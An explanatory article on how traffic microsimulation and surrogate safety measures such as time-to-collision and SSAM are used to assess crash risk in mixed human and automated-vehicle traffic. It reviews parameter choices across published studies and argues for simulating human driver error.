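# Simulating human driver errors alongside automated vehicles to assess safety in mixed traffic

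## How traffic simulations move vehicles and measure safety

Traffic microsimulation is a computer model that moves each vehicle on a road separately, step by step, using rules for following, lane changing and giving way. According to the short history in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (Astarita and Giofré, 2019), engineers began simulating traffic on computers in the 1950s, mostly to forecast delays and queues, and researchers first applied the method to safety around 1980. Planners now use it to estimate how safe roads will be in mixed traffic, where human drivers share the road with automated vehicles, whose software does some or all of the driving. A typical study simulates the same road several times, raises the automated share (the percentage of simulated vehicles that are automated, often called the penetration rate) with each run, and records how some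 measure of danger changes.

Much of the safety benefit expected from automation comes from reducing driver error, a failure to see, judge, decide or act that makes a driver deviate from safe driving. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) reports that human behaviour contributes to about 94 percent of crashes, the road environment to 34 percent and vehicle failures to 12 percent. These shares overlap because one crash often has several causes, so the 94 percent is not an estimate of the share that automation would prevent. The human drivers in standard simulations make no mistakes that lead to a crash, so a study that compares them with automated vehicles leaves out most of the expected benefit.

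The human driver's role depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. Software controls either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, but the driver must watch the road throughout and can still look away at the wrong moment. A Level 3 system drives by itself under certain conditions but may require a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such handover within the area or conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere.

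### Time steps and car-following

A microsimulation divides time into short steps, commonly between a tenth of a second and a second. At each step, the program applies the rules to the vehicles' positions and speeds to calculate each vehicle's acceleration, then updates the speeds and positions. Arrival times and driver characteristics are usually partly random, so analysts run a scenario repeatedly with different random seeds and average the results. Federal Highway Administration engineers used ten runs per scenario to compare road designs.

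Most simulation studies of mixed traffic use SUMO, VISSIM or Aimsun. SUMO is free, open-source software from the German Aerospace Center, while VISSIM and Aimsun are commercial products. Each program has its own default car-following model, a formula that calculates a vehicle's acceleration or speed from its current speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds. The defaults are Stefan Krauss's model in SUMO, Rainer Wiedemann's in VISSIM and Peter Gipps's in Aimsun.

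Researchers often replace these defaults with the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2008), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It has few parameters, and each has a plain physical meaning. The acceleration of a vehicle is

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

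where the desired gap $s^*$ is

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\dot v$ | acceleration of the following vehicle | to be found |
| $v$ | its speed | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| $v_0$ | the speed its driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) |
| $s$ | gap from its front bumper to the leader's rear bumper | 40 m |
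| $\Delta v$ | its speed minus the leader's speed | 0 m/s |
| $s_0$ | gap kept at a standstill | 2 m |
| $T$ | desired time headway | 1.5 s |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | exponent that shapes how acceleration fades near $v_0$ | 4 |

The first two terms in the square brackets describe a driver alone on the road, who accelerates at $a$ from a standstill and stops accelerating at $v_0$. The last term is the braking that the leader causes. It grows with the square of the ratio of the driver's desired gap to the actual gap.

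In the example both cars travel at 25 m/s, so the part of $s^*$ that depends on $\Delta v$ vanishes and the desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.5 = 39.5 m. The free-road term is (25/33.3)⁴ ≈ 0.318 and the braking term is (39.5/40)² ≈ 0.975. The acceleration is therefore 1 − 0.318 − 0.975 ≈ −0.29 m/s², a gentle slowing. The driver slows even though the 40 m gap is larger than the desired gap, because the free-road term, which limits the speed to 120 km/h, also reduces the acceleration. At 25 m/s, the two terms add up to 1 and the acceleration is zero only when the gap is about 48 m. With a time step of 0.1 s, the program would lower the speed to about 24.97 m/s, move the car 2.5 m forward and repeat the calculation.

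If the leader drives at 20 m/s instead, the closing speed of 5 m/s adds about 51 m to the desired gap, which becomes 90.5 m, and the formula gives a deceleration of 4.4 m/s². The driver starts braking firmly while the cars are still 40 m apart.

### Changing lanes and giving way

Car-following covers driving within one lane. For the rest of driving, microsimulation relies mainly on gap acceptance, in which a driver makes a manoeuvre only if the gap in the other stream of traffic is large enough. A lane change involves two gaps, the lead gap to the vehicle that would be in front in the new lane and the lag gap to the vehicle that would be behind. Azevedo, Cardoso and Ben-Akiva (2018), in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis Using Traffic Microscopic Simulation*, note that modellers generally treat the two separately, and that most programs do not model the sideways movement in detail. A turn across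 oncoming traffic similarly requires a minimum gap, set in seconds. The Federal Highway Administration's engineers tried settings of 4, 5 and 6 seconds in VISSIM and counted the conflicts under each.

Simulations often pair the Intelligent Driver Model with a lane-changing rule called MOBIL, which uses the car-following formula to calculate every affected driver's acceleration after a lane change. The driver changes lanes only if their gain in acceleration exceeds the loss to others, weighted by a politeness factor. To prevent dangerous cut-ins, the rule also requires that the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit.

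Modellers must set the parameters of all these rules, as well as the traffic demand. Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, cite an estimate that data collection, model building and calibration (adjusting the parameters until the output matches observed data) take between 180 and 4,500 working hours for one freeway model. Modellers usually calibrate to flows, speeds and travel times, and a model can match all of these without simulating drivers realistically. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, make a similar criticism of the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, which reproduce overall traffic patterns but have difficulty reproducing the variety of individual behaviour.

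### Why simulated drivers almost never crash

The simulated drivers described above receive the exact gap to the car ahead and the exact speed difference, and they respond at every time step. Unlike real drivers, they never glance at a phone or misjudge how fast the car ahead is slowing. The basic Intelligent Driver Model also has no reaction time, because the acceleration at any instant depends on the gap and speeds at that same instant.

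Even with perfect information, a simulated driver could crash if it braked too weakly, so the form of the braking term matters. A car approaching a standing obstacle at speed $v$ from distance $s$ needs a constant deceleration of at least $b_k = v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. Treiber and colleagues show that, when the closing-speed part of the desired gap dominates, the model brakes at $b_k^2/b$, where $b$ is the comfortable deceleration, here 1.5 m/s². At 25 m/s and 300 m from the obstacle, $b_k$ is 1.04 m/s² and the simulated driver brakes at only 0.72 m/s², so it must brake harder later. At 150 m, $b_k$ has risen to 2.08 m/s² and the driver brakes at 2.9 m/s², more than needed, which brings the required deceleration back towards the comfortable value. This correction comes from squaring the ratio of desired to actual gap, and Treiber and colleagues note that with an exponent of 1 or less it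 disappears and collisions become possible.

Treiber and colleagues wanted their car-following model to be free of collisions, and they listed this first among its advantages. Their paper was about how jams form, so collisions would have been a nuisance. Some earlier models had avoided them only by allowing accelerations of the order of 30 m/s², or by assuming that drivers adjust their speed in less than 0.9 s, when the realistic figure is 10 to 40 s.

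The commercial and open-source programs take the same approach. In the Krauss model, a vehicle never drives too fast to stop behind its leader. According to SUMO's documentation, rear-end collisions in normal driving happen only with unsafe settings, such as a desired headway shorter than the simulation step, which is 1 s by default. A car at 25 m/s with a headway of 0.5 s keeps about 12.5 m behind its leader, plus the standstill gap, but travels 25 m before the program next updates its speed. A user who wants to force a crash by commanding a vehicle directly must also switch off the program's safety checks. Researchers have since added delays and misjudgements to the car-following formula to produce crashes that resemble those of human drivers.

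### Conflicts in place of crashes

A traffic model that doesn't simulate crashes can't produce a crash rate, so safety studies count conflicts, which are encounters in which two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. Researchers at General Motors began recording conflicts at real intersections in the late 1960s, before the idea was used in simulation. Their observers watched for hard braking and swerving.

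Their motive was that crashes are too rare to measure quickly. The Federal Highway Administration's report gives the example of unsignalised intersections that all have the same true rate of 4 crashes a year. Over three years they would average 12 crashes each, but chance alone would spread most of the counts between 5 and 19. Narrowing the spread to about 20 percent either way would take roughly 100 crashes per intersection, or 25 years of records, and the traffic would change in that time. Conflicts are far more common. The report found about 20,000 for every crash, and a simulation can produce them for a road that nobody has built yet.

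Analysts identify conflicts using surrogate safety measures, which are numbers computed from vehicle movements that stand in for crash risk. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Two-dimensional ETTC–labeled longitudinal and lateral conflicts*, sort these measures into time-based, deceleration-based and distance-based groups. Most simulation studies rely on a few time-based and deceleration-based measures.

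Time-to-collision is the number of seconds left before two vehicles collide if both keep their present speed and path. For a car behind another in the same lane it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$TTC = \frac{s}{\Delta v}$$

A car 40 m behind a leader and 5 m/s faster has a time-to-collision of 8 s. At the same closing speed, a 6 m gap gives 1.2 s. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the measure has no finite value, however short the gap. Two cars travelling at 25 m/s with 5 m between them therefore count as safe by this measure, although light braking by the leader would probably cause a crash if the second driver were looking elsewhere. Tang and colleagues point out more generally that assuming constant speed can understate risk when traffic is disturbed.

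Required deceleration, or deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is the constant braking that would just bring the follower down to the leader's speed before contact. Azevedo and colleagues write it as

$$DRAC = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2s}$$

A car closing at 5 m/s on the vehicle ahead must brake at 0.31 m/s² to avoid a collision if the gap is 40 m, and at 2.1 m/s² if it is 6 m. At 40 m, the Intelligent Driver Model braked at 4.4 m/s², about fourteen times what was needed. A driver that cautious will seldom get into a conflict by following another car, so a low count of rear-end conflicts between such drivers is partly a result of the model's formula.

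Post-encroachment time is useful when vehicles' paths cross. It is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a turning car clears a point at 10.0 s and an oncoming car reaches it at 11.2 s, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 s. A value of zero means they collided. Unlike time-to-collision, it doesn't require guessing what the vehicles were going to do.

In 1987, the Swedish researcher Christer Hydén arranged traffic encounters in a pyramid. At the base are undisturbed passages, in which road users pass without affecting each other. Above them are potential conflicts, slight conflicts, serious conflicts and finally crashes, each rarer than the layer below. If the proportions between layers are stable, researchers can estimate the number of crashes by counting events in a lower layer. Azevedo and colleagues say those proportions are the hard part to estimate, and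 validation studies have to test how well conflicts predict crashes in practice.

Astarita and Giofré raise a different objection. The pyramid shows that serious conflicts are rare and crashes rarer, but it doesn't explain how a conflict becomes a crash. They add that a crash can start near the base of the pyramid. For example, two cars may pass in opposite directions on an ordinary road, each in its own lane. Their paths never cross, so no conflict measure counts them, yet a moment's inattention by either driver could cause a head-on collision. This is a good argument, and it applies most strongly to microsimulation, which produces conflicts and ordinary interactions but no crashes.

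### What the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model does

The usual tool for counting simulated conflicts is the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), free software that the Federal Highway Administration released in 2008. It reads a file, written by a separate simulation program, that lists each vehicle's position and dimensions about every tenth of a second. The agency's current page, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview*, describes version 3.0, from 2017, which can distinguish vehicles on a bridge from those underneath.

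SSAM divides the road area into a grid of squares about 15 m wide so that it only has to compare vehicles that come near each other. At each time step, it projects every vehicle 1.5 s ahead, which is the default threshold for time-to-collision. The projection keeps the vehicle's current speed but follows the path the vehicle later takes in the file, so a turning car still turns. SSAM treats each vehicle as a rectangle and lists a pair as a conflict if their projected rectangles overlap. It then shortens the projection by a tenth of a second at a time until the rectangles no longer overlap. For the car 6 m behind a leader that is 5 m/s slower, the overlap ends at about 1.2 s.

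SSAM tracks the pair until the danger has passed and stores the lowest time-to-collision and post-encroachment time. It also records how hard the second vehicle braked, which differs from the required deceleration above, and estimates how much each vehicle's velocity would have changed in a collision, as an indication of severity. It then classifies the conflict by type. If the type is unclear from lane data, SSAM uses the angle between the two paths, classifying angles below 30 degrees as rear-end conflicts, angles above 85 degrees as crossing conflicts, and angles in between as lane-change conflicts. Analysts then use a statistical test to compare the average conflict counts for two road designs or two shares of automated vehicles.

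### The "crashes" in the output

SSAM output often contains events with a time-to-collision of zero, meaning that two vehicles occupied the same space. These apparent crashes are faults in the simulation. Engineers on the Federal Highway Administration's project initially assumed there would be none, but found them in all four programs they tested: VISSIM, Aimsun, Paramics and TEXAS. One signalised intersection in TEXAS averaged 33 such crashes per simulated hour in light traffic and 649 in heavy traffic. By comparison, 49 real intersections discussed in the same report averaged about 20 crashes a year. Models in VISSIM produced fewer false crashes, in some cases about one an hour, but that is still hundreds of times the real rate.

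Astarita and Giofré attribute these events to graphical inaccuracies, and some developers had likewise told the project that the overlaps came from the animation. The Federal Highway Administration's report rejects that explanation. It found that the driver and vehicle logic itself did not avoid collisions in every kind of encounter. The rules use simplified vehicle dimensions and allow a slow vehicle to slide almost sideways into the next lane. Overlaps also depend on where a user places the links and connectors that make up the simulated road, and in VISSIM and Aimsun many occurred where vehicles entered or left a link. More detailed avoidance rules would have slowed the programs down and improved forecasts of delay only slightly.

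The engineers therefore deleted every event with a time-to-collision of zero, and every conflict in which neither vehicle exceeded 16 km/h, before they compared designs. In the light-traffic TEXAS case, this removed about two thirds of all recorded events. SSAM can also exclude chosen areas, such as the ends of links. No simulated driver in these events was distracted or misjudged a gap, and their number can change when a user redraws a connector, so a crash count that included them would reflect how the road network was drawn.

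## Choosing what separates human drivers from automated vehicles

Modellers who simulate mixed traffic have to decide how the automated vehicles will drive differently from the human drivers. Simulation programs come with default settings for human drivers, but there are no equally established settings for automated vehicles because companies publish little data on how theirs drive. Most modellers choose a difference in driving style, so the automated vehicles keep shorter headways, react faster or vary their speed less than the human drivers. In these studies, neither kind of vehicle makes mistakes that could cause a crash.

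### Studies that change only the driving style

In these studies, the modeller calibrates a simulation of a real road, adds automated vehicles as a second vehicle type with altered settings, and varies their share of traffic. The modeller then counts the conflicts at each share, usually with the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM).

*Studying the Safety Impact of Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measures* (Morando, Tian and colleagues, 2018) simulated human drivers and Level 4 automated vehicles in VISSIM at a signalised intersection in Melbourne and a roundabout in Schenectady, New York. The human drivers had VISSIM's default settings, which meant they kept a headway of 0.9 s, stopped 1.5 m behind the car in front and let their following distance vary by up to 4 m. The automated vehicles were tested with two sets of values, one from the engineering consultancy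 Atkins and one from PTV, which develops VISSIM. With the Atkins values, they kept a headway of 0.5 s, stopped 0.5 m behind the car in front and did not let their following distance vary. At the intersection, human drivers aimed for speeds between 65 and 75 km/h and automated vehicles for speeds between 69 and 71 km/h.

With the Atkins values, conflicts at the intersection fell from 863 an hour when every driver was human to 623 at an automated share of 50 percent and 412 at 100 percent, a total drop of 52 percent. At the roundabout, the count stayed at about 450 up to an automated share of 25 percent and then fell to 173 at 100 percent.

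Vehicles following at about half the distance got into fewer conflicts. Vehicles that all aim for nearly the same speed and closely match the leader's speed changes seldom close on each other quickly, so their time-to-collision can stay long despite the shorter gaps. Part of the drop also came from how the team counted conflicts between automated vehicles, a separate choice from how the vehicles drive.

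Morando and colleagues simulated only Level 4 vehicles, but several levels will share the road for years. *Studying traffic safety during the transition period* (Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues, 2023) therefore modelled Levels 1 to 4 alongside human drivers on 20 km of the GR-30 motorway at Granada, Spain. In its Aimsun simulations, the reaction time in the car-following model was 0.8 s for human drivers and for vehicles at Levels 1 and 2, where a person still has to respond. It was 0.5 s at Level 3 and 0.1 s at Level 4. Human drivers exceeded the speed limit by 10 percent on average and sometimes moved into a gap that was too small, which Aimsun calls imprudent lane changing. Level 3 and 4 vehicles aimed for the speed limit, never changed lanes imprudently and helped to open gaps for others.

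The team simulated nine fleets, from all human to all Level 4, and averaged 15 runs of one hour for each.

| Fleet | Human | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Conflicts | Change from fleet A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3,251 | – |
| B | 75% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 2,637 | −18.9% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1,675 | −48.5% |
| D | 40% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 1,137 | −65.0% |
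| E | 20% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 899 | −72.3% |
| F | 5% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 648 | −80.1% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 398 | −87.7% |
| H | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 199 | −93.9% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 192 | −94.1% |

Miqdady and colleagues also recorded which vehicle was following in each conflict, since the follower can usually prevent it. In fleet B, human drivers were the followers in 8 percent more conflicts than their share of the traffic would predict, while Level 3 vehicles were the followers in 91 percent fewer. In fleet F, where only one vehicle in twenty had a human driver, humans were the followers in more than twice as many conflicts as predicted. The team concluded that human drivers contribute more to conflicts, but the simulated drivers did so because the team gave them slower reactions and looser lane-changing rules. The simulation did not include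 drivers who fail to notice the car ahead.

Modellers still separate human drivers from automated vehicles by their driving parameters. In her doctoral thesis, *Multilevel crash risk assessment under autonomous vehicle integration*, Oikonomou (2026) expects automated vehicles to reduce crashes "by limiting human error", but her vehicle types differ in Aimsun driving parameters, including reaction time, headway, aggressiveness and clearance. She averaged the values from 54 earlier studies, selected from 934. Her four types were Levels 0–1, Levels 2–3, Levels 4–5 and a more aggressive version of Levels 4–5, and she combined them in fifteen fleets. She simulated the morning peak in central Athens, with about 21,000 trips, nearly a third of them by motorcycle, on 47 km of road.

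Oikonomou converted each simulated conflict into a probability of a crash. Traffic density, queue length, lane changing and the type of junction control predicted crash risk better than the make-up of the fleet did. Risk rose slightly as the share of Level 2–3 vehicles grew, which she attributes to the mixture of driving behaviours, and fell as the share of Level 4–5 vehicles grew. She notes that simulated traffic is "crash-free", so her estimates describe the effect of smoother or more varied driving, and any benefit from removing inattention would be additional.

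Driving style can also make the results worse. Granà, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *Connected Automated and Human-Driven Vehicle Mixed Traffic in Urban Freeway Interchanges*, simulated six interchanges in Sicily and four in Miami, all with traffic at capacity. Their automated vehicles kept a headway of 0.6 s and did not drift. As the automated share grew, rear-end conflicts fell steadily at three interchanges and rose at three others. At two more, they fell until the share reached 40 percent and then rose suddenly. The last two showed no clear trend. Granà and colleagues attribute the increases at two interchanges to straight sections of road that encouraged vehicles to speed up and then slow abruptly.

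Some researchers vary the automated vehicle's driving style. Dinar, Qurashi and colleagues tested aggressive, normal and cautious versions in VISSIM, using values from CoEXist, a European research project (*How Do Humanlike Behaviors of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Affect Traffic Conditions*, 2024). The effect on traffic was generally favourable up to a point that depended on how many vehicles were interacting. The table compares their settings with those of the other VISSIM studies. The last column gives the standstill distance plus the distance a vehicle covers during its headway at 25 m/s (90 km/h).

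| Vehicle | Headway | Standstill distance | Drift | Following gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, VISSIM default | 0.9 s | 1.5 m | 4 m | 24 m |
| Automated, Morando and colleagues, Atkins values | 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 0 m | 13 m |
| Automated, Morando and colleagues, PTV values | 0.45 s | 0.75 m | 2 m | 12 m |
| Automated, Granà and colleagues | 0.6 s | 1.0 m | 0 m | 16 m |
| Automated aggressive, Dinar and colleagues | 0.6 s | 1.0 m | 0 m | 16 m |
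| Automated normal, Dinar and colleagues | 0.9 s | 1.5 m | 0 m | 24 m |
| Automated cautious, Dinar and colleagues | 1.5 s | 1.5 m | 0 m | 39 m |

An "automated vehicle" in this literature may thus follow at half or one and a half times the distance a human driver keeps. The normal version has the same following gap, reaction threshold and acceleration as VISSIM's default human driver, and differs only in the settings that control how much its speed and following distance fluctuate.

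### How far the settings decide the result

In *Traffic Safety Sensitivity Analysis of Parameters* (2023), the Granada team of Miqdady, de Oña and de Oña tested how much each setting matters on a 10 km stretch of the same motorway. They started from Aimsun's default human driver and changed one parameter at a time, running each value 15 times and counting conflicts with a time-to-collision below 1.5 s. The defaults produced 218 conflicts.

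| Parameter | Default | New value | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.8 s | 0.5 s | 105 |
| Reaction time | 0.8 s | 0.1 s | 50 |
| Clearance at standstill | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 497 |
| Clearance at standstill | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 153 |
| Maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1,613 |
| Normal deceleration | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 330 |
| Sensitivity factor | 1.0 | 0.7 | 649 |
| Sensitivity factor | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1,517 |

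Faster reactions alone removed 77 percent of the conflicts, and weaker acceleration alone multiplied them by seven. Four other parameters, including the maximum number of vehicles in a platoon and the sideways distance between vehicles, made no significant difference.

These results matter because modellers disagree even on whether to raise or lower some parameters for automated vehicles. Miqdady and colleagues list one study that reduced maximum acceleration from 2.5 m/s² for human drivers to 1.0 m/s² for Level 4, on the view that automated vehicles will drive gently, and another that raised it from 1.4 to 2.2 m/s². In their own study of nine fleets, they combined a reaction time of 0.1 s with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² for Level 4. When each is changed alone, the shorter reaction time sharply reduces conflicts and the lower acceleration sharply increases them. The 94 percent fall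 in fleet I is therefore the net result of choices with opposing effects.

The sensitivity factor is more troubling because studies disagree about its effect. It multiplies the braking that a driver expects from the car ahead, so a driver with a factor above 1 expects harder braking and stays farther back. Before the fleet study, Miqdady and colleagues tried factors of 1.25 and 1.5 on Level 4 vehicles and found 21 and 24 percent fewer conflicts, so they set the factor above 1 for Levels 3 and 4. In the sensitivity analysis, published the same year, a factor of 1.3 produced seven times as many conflicts as the default. Levitate, a European research project, chose 0.7 for cautious automated vehicles, which tripled the conflicts in the sensitivity analysis.

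Absolute counts also vary between the studies. The fleet study recorded 3,251 conflicts among human drivers on 20 km of the GR-30, while the sensitivity analysis recorded 218 for default drivers on 10 km. Both used traffic data from the same hour of day. The difference in length explains a factor of about two, and the rest must come from how the team built the two models.

The result also depends on the time-to-collision that counts as a conflict. SSAM's default threshold of 1.5 s comes from human driving. Morando and colleagues kept it for every encounter that involved a human driver, but argued that two automated vehicles can safely come closer because they react sooner. For those pairs they tried thresholds of 1 s and 0.75 s on the same simulated vehicle movements. When all vehicles were automated, conflicts at the intersection fell by about 20 percent with the 1 s threshold and 52 percent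 with the 0.75 s threshold. At the roundabout they fell by 29 and 62 percent.

Miqdady and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 s in the fleet study whenever a Level 3 or 4 vehicle was following, which helps explain why those vehicles were so seldom the followers in a conflict. A lower threshold is reasonable in principle, since a vehicle that brakes after 0.1 s needs less warning than a person. But neither team had crash data to show which threshold would make the two kinds of conflict equally dangerous. The team criticises an earlier study by Xie and colleagues, which found that more automation could lead to more conflicts, for using one threshold for every vehicle.

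Because modellers have so many free choices, published results vary widely. In the motorway studies that Miqdady and colleagues reviewed, replacing every human driver with a Level 4 vehicle cut conflicts by between 8.6 and 94 percent. They note that other parameter values might change their own outcome. Reviewing more studies does not settle which values are right, because most come from earlier simulations or from expectations about future vehicles. Oikonomou's average over 54 studies fairly summarises what modellers assume, but real vehicles may drive quite differently.

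### The argument that error must be the main difference

Astarita and Giofré argue that an assessment of mixed traffic is realistic only if human error, not driving style, is the main difference between human-driven and automated vehicles. Their own method makes simulated drivers stop reacting for a few seconds.

The argument needs four claims to hold:

- Most crashes happen because a driver fails for a moment.
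- Simulated drivers do not fail in this way.
- Automated vehicles fail in this way much less often than people do.
- The other differences between the vehicles, such as headway and acceleration, affect crashes less than these failures do.

If all four are true, a study that changes only driving style leaves out the largest effect of automation.

The claim that simulated drivers make no errors is nearly right, because the programs give them perfect information. In the Granada fleet study, however, some simulated human drivers broke the speed limit and moved into gaps that were too small, and a crash investigator would class both as errors. But these drivers never failed to notice another vehicle, so the drivers around them always responded in time.

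### What the 94 percent figure measures

The claim that driver failures cause most crashes usually rests on *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short statistical summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators went to the scene of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, a sample the agency weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, the investigators normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent, and could not determine it in the other 2 percent. These shares do not overlap, whereas the Federal Highway Administration's do, because it counts every factor that contributed to a crash.

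NHTSA divides the driver's critical reasons into five groups. The last column of the table shows each group's share of all crashes, recalculated from the agency's estimated numbers.

| Type of error | Examples | Share of crashes assigned to drivers | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | inattention, distraction, not looking properly | 41% | 39% |
| Decision | driving too fast for conditions, misjudging a gap, illegal manoeuvre | 33% | 31% |
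| Performance | overcorrecting, poor control of direction | 11% | 10% |
| Non-performance | mostly falling asleep | 7% | 7% |
| Other | | 8% | 7% |

Astarita and Giofré have in mind a driver who stops responding for a while. This fits the recognition and non-performance groups, which together make up about 45 percent of all crashes in the survey. Astarita and Giofré also cite a 2003 estimate that distraction causes 30 percent of the crashes reported to US police. Drivers who made decision errors were mostly paying attention but chose badly. The claim that driver failures lead to most crashes is therefore well supported only if "failure" includes bad decisions as well as lapses of attention. A simulation that includes only lapses would leave out drivers who speed or misjudge a gap.

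The survey does not show that removing the driver would remove these crashes. NHTSA warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. It is often only the last failure in a chain. If a driver took an icy bend too fast and slid off the road, the investigators would record a decision error, although the ice and perhaps a missing warning sign also contributed. An automated vehicle that misjudged the ice would slide off too. The investigators also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily have missed a fault in the engine or steering. They collected their data before most drivers owned smartphones.

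Researchers often leave out these warnings. Brill, Payre and colleagues (2023) point out in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* that several publications cite the 94 percent figure to suggest that automated vehicles could reduce road deaths. In the introduction to the Granada fleet study, Miqdady and colleagues write that Santokh Singh, the document's author, claimed automated vehicles could cut crashes by 94 percent, but the document never mentions automated vehicles.

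This doesn't refute Astarita and Giofré, who need only the weaker claim that errors play a large part in crashes. But a modeller can't assume that replacing human drivers with automated vehicles would prevent 94 percent of crashes. The number prevented depends on how an automated vehicle would have handled the same situation, such as an icy bend, and a simulation of errors has to work that out case by case.

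### Automated vehicles that fail and driving styles that matter

The claim that automated vehicles rarely fail is the hardest to test. It is doubtful at Levels 1 and 2, because a person still has to watch the road and may well do so less carefully when the car does most of the driving. At higher levels, it depends on how often the technology goes wrong and whether its mistakes are serious.

Papadoulis, Imprialou and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating and Modelling the Safety Impact of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, added sensor error to the automated vehicles in a motorway simulation and compared four levels of error with perfect sensors.

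| Automated share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, perfect sensors | 730 | 641 | 358 | 130 | 60 |
| Conflicts, range over four levels of sensor error | 730 | 623–645 | 300–357 | 134–141 | 53–63 |

Sensor error barely changed the counts. They were slightly higher at a share of 75 percent and slightly lower at 50 percent, and they did not rise steadily with the level of error. This is some evidence that a study can treat automated vehicles as nearly free of error without distorting its results, but it is limited because a noisy sensor is a mild failure. A human driver looking at a phone misses the car ahead entirely for several seconds, and the equivalent failure in an automated vehicle would be software that did not detect the car at all. Researchers have found more serious failures in the open-source driving program Autoware, and driverless cars do crash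 on public roads.

Astarita and Giofré's argument can hold despite this objection. Automated vehicles can make mistakes and still differ from human drivers mainly in error, as long as they err much less often. A modeller who accepts the argument should therefore give both kinds of vehicle an error rate. Setting the automated rate to zero would assume the benefit that the study is supposed to measure.

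The weakest claim is that driving style matters less than error. The Granada results show that style can change the number of conflicts sevenfold. Those conflicts are between drivers who always respond, so they are weak evidence about crashes, but style also affects how much harm an error does, because a glance at a phone that is harmless at a long headway can cause a crash at a short one. If two cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the leader brakes at 4 m/s² while the follower does nothing, the gap shrinks by 2*t*² metres after *t* seconds. A follower with the 24 m gap of VISSIM's default human hits the leader after about 3.5 s, compared with 4.4 s for the 39 m gap of the cautious automated vehicle and 2.4 s for a 12 m gap.

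The same model therefore has to include both headway and human error. A modeller can still find out which matters more by simulating the same mixed fleet four times, with human errors switched on or off and the automated vehicles either copying human headways or using their own. The two runs without errors reproduce the usual study. Comparing the two runs with errors shows how much of the change in crashes comes from headway alone. If headway mattered as much as error, Astarita and Giofré would be wrong to call error the main difference, but still right that a study needs to include it.

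Separating human drivers from automated vehicles by headway rather than error rate has only a limited practical advantage. Researchers have measured human headways on real roads, but the headways in studies of future automated vehicles are mostly assumptions. Modellers can't look up human error rates in the same way, but they can estimate them from crash records. Some simulations already include milder errors. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning* (2025) describes an Intelligent Driver Model in which human drivers react late and misestimate what the car ahead is doing. Human drivers in connected vehicles, which exchange speed and position by radio, do not misestimate when they follow another connected vehicle, so better information removes part of the human error in this model.

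### A simple sum with error in it

This calculation illustrates how error rates could enter a comparison of fleets. It is not a published result, and its input values are chosen for easy arithmetic. Let *p* be the automated share. Let *r* be the rate at which automated vehicles make errors that could cause a crash, divided by the rate for human drivers. Let *e* be the extra chance that an automated vehicle avoids a crash when another vehicle's error threatens it, compared with a human driver in the same position.

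Human drivers make up 1 − *p* of the traffic and err at a rate of 1, while automated vehicles make up *p* and err at a rate of *r*. The average error rate is therefore (1 − *p*) + *pr*. Each error threatens another vehicle, which is automated with probability *p* and then escapes with an extra probability of *e*. A fraction *pe* of the threatened crashes therefore does not happen. Multiplying the two parts gives the number of crashes relative to traffic with human drivers only:

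$$\text{relative crashes} = \left[(1-p)+pr\right](1-pe)$$

Suppose half the vehicles are automated (*p* = 0.5), they err a fifth as often as people (*r* = 0.2), and they avoid 30 percent of the crashes that a human driver would not (*e* = 0.3). The average error rate is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 of the threatened crashes still happen. The result is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, so crashes fall by about half. Most of the reduction comes from the lower error rate, which alone would bring crashes down to 0.60.

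The usual study cannot produce such a figure, because its all-human fleet has no crashes to compare with.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- Automated vehicles drive as far as the others and on the same roads.
- The two kinds of vehicle mix at random. If automated vehicles tended to travel in platoons, human errors would threaten them less often than *p* suggests.
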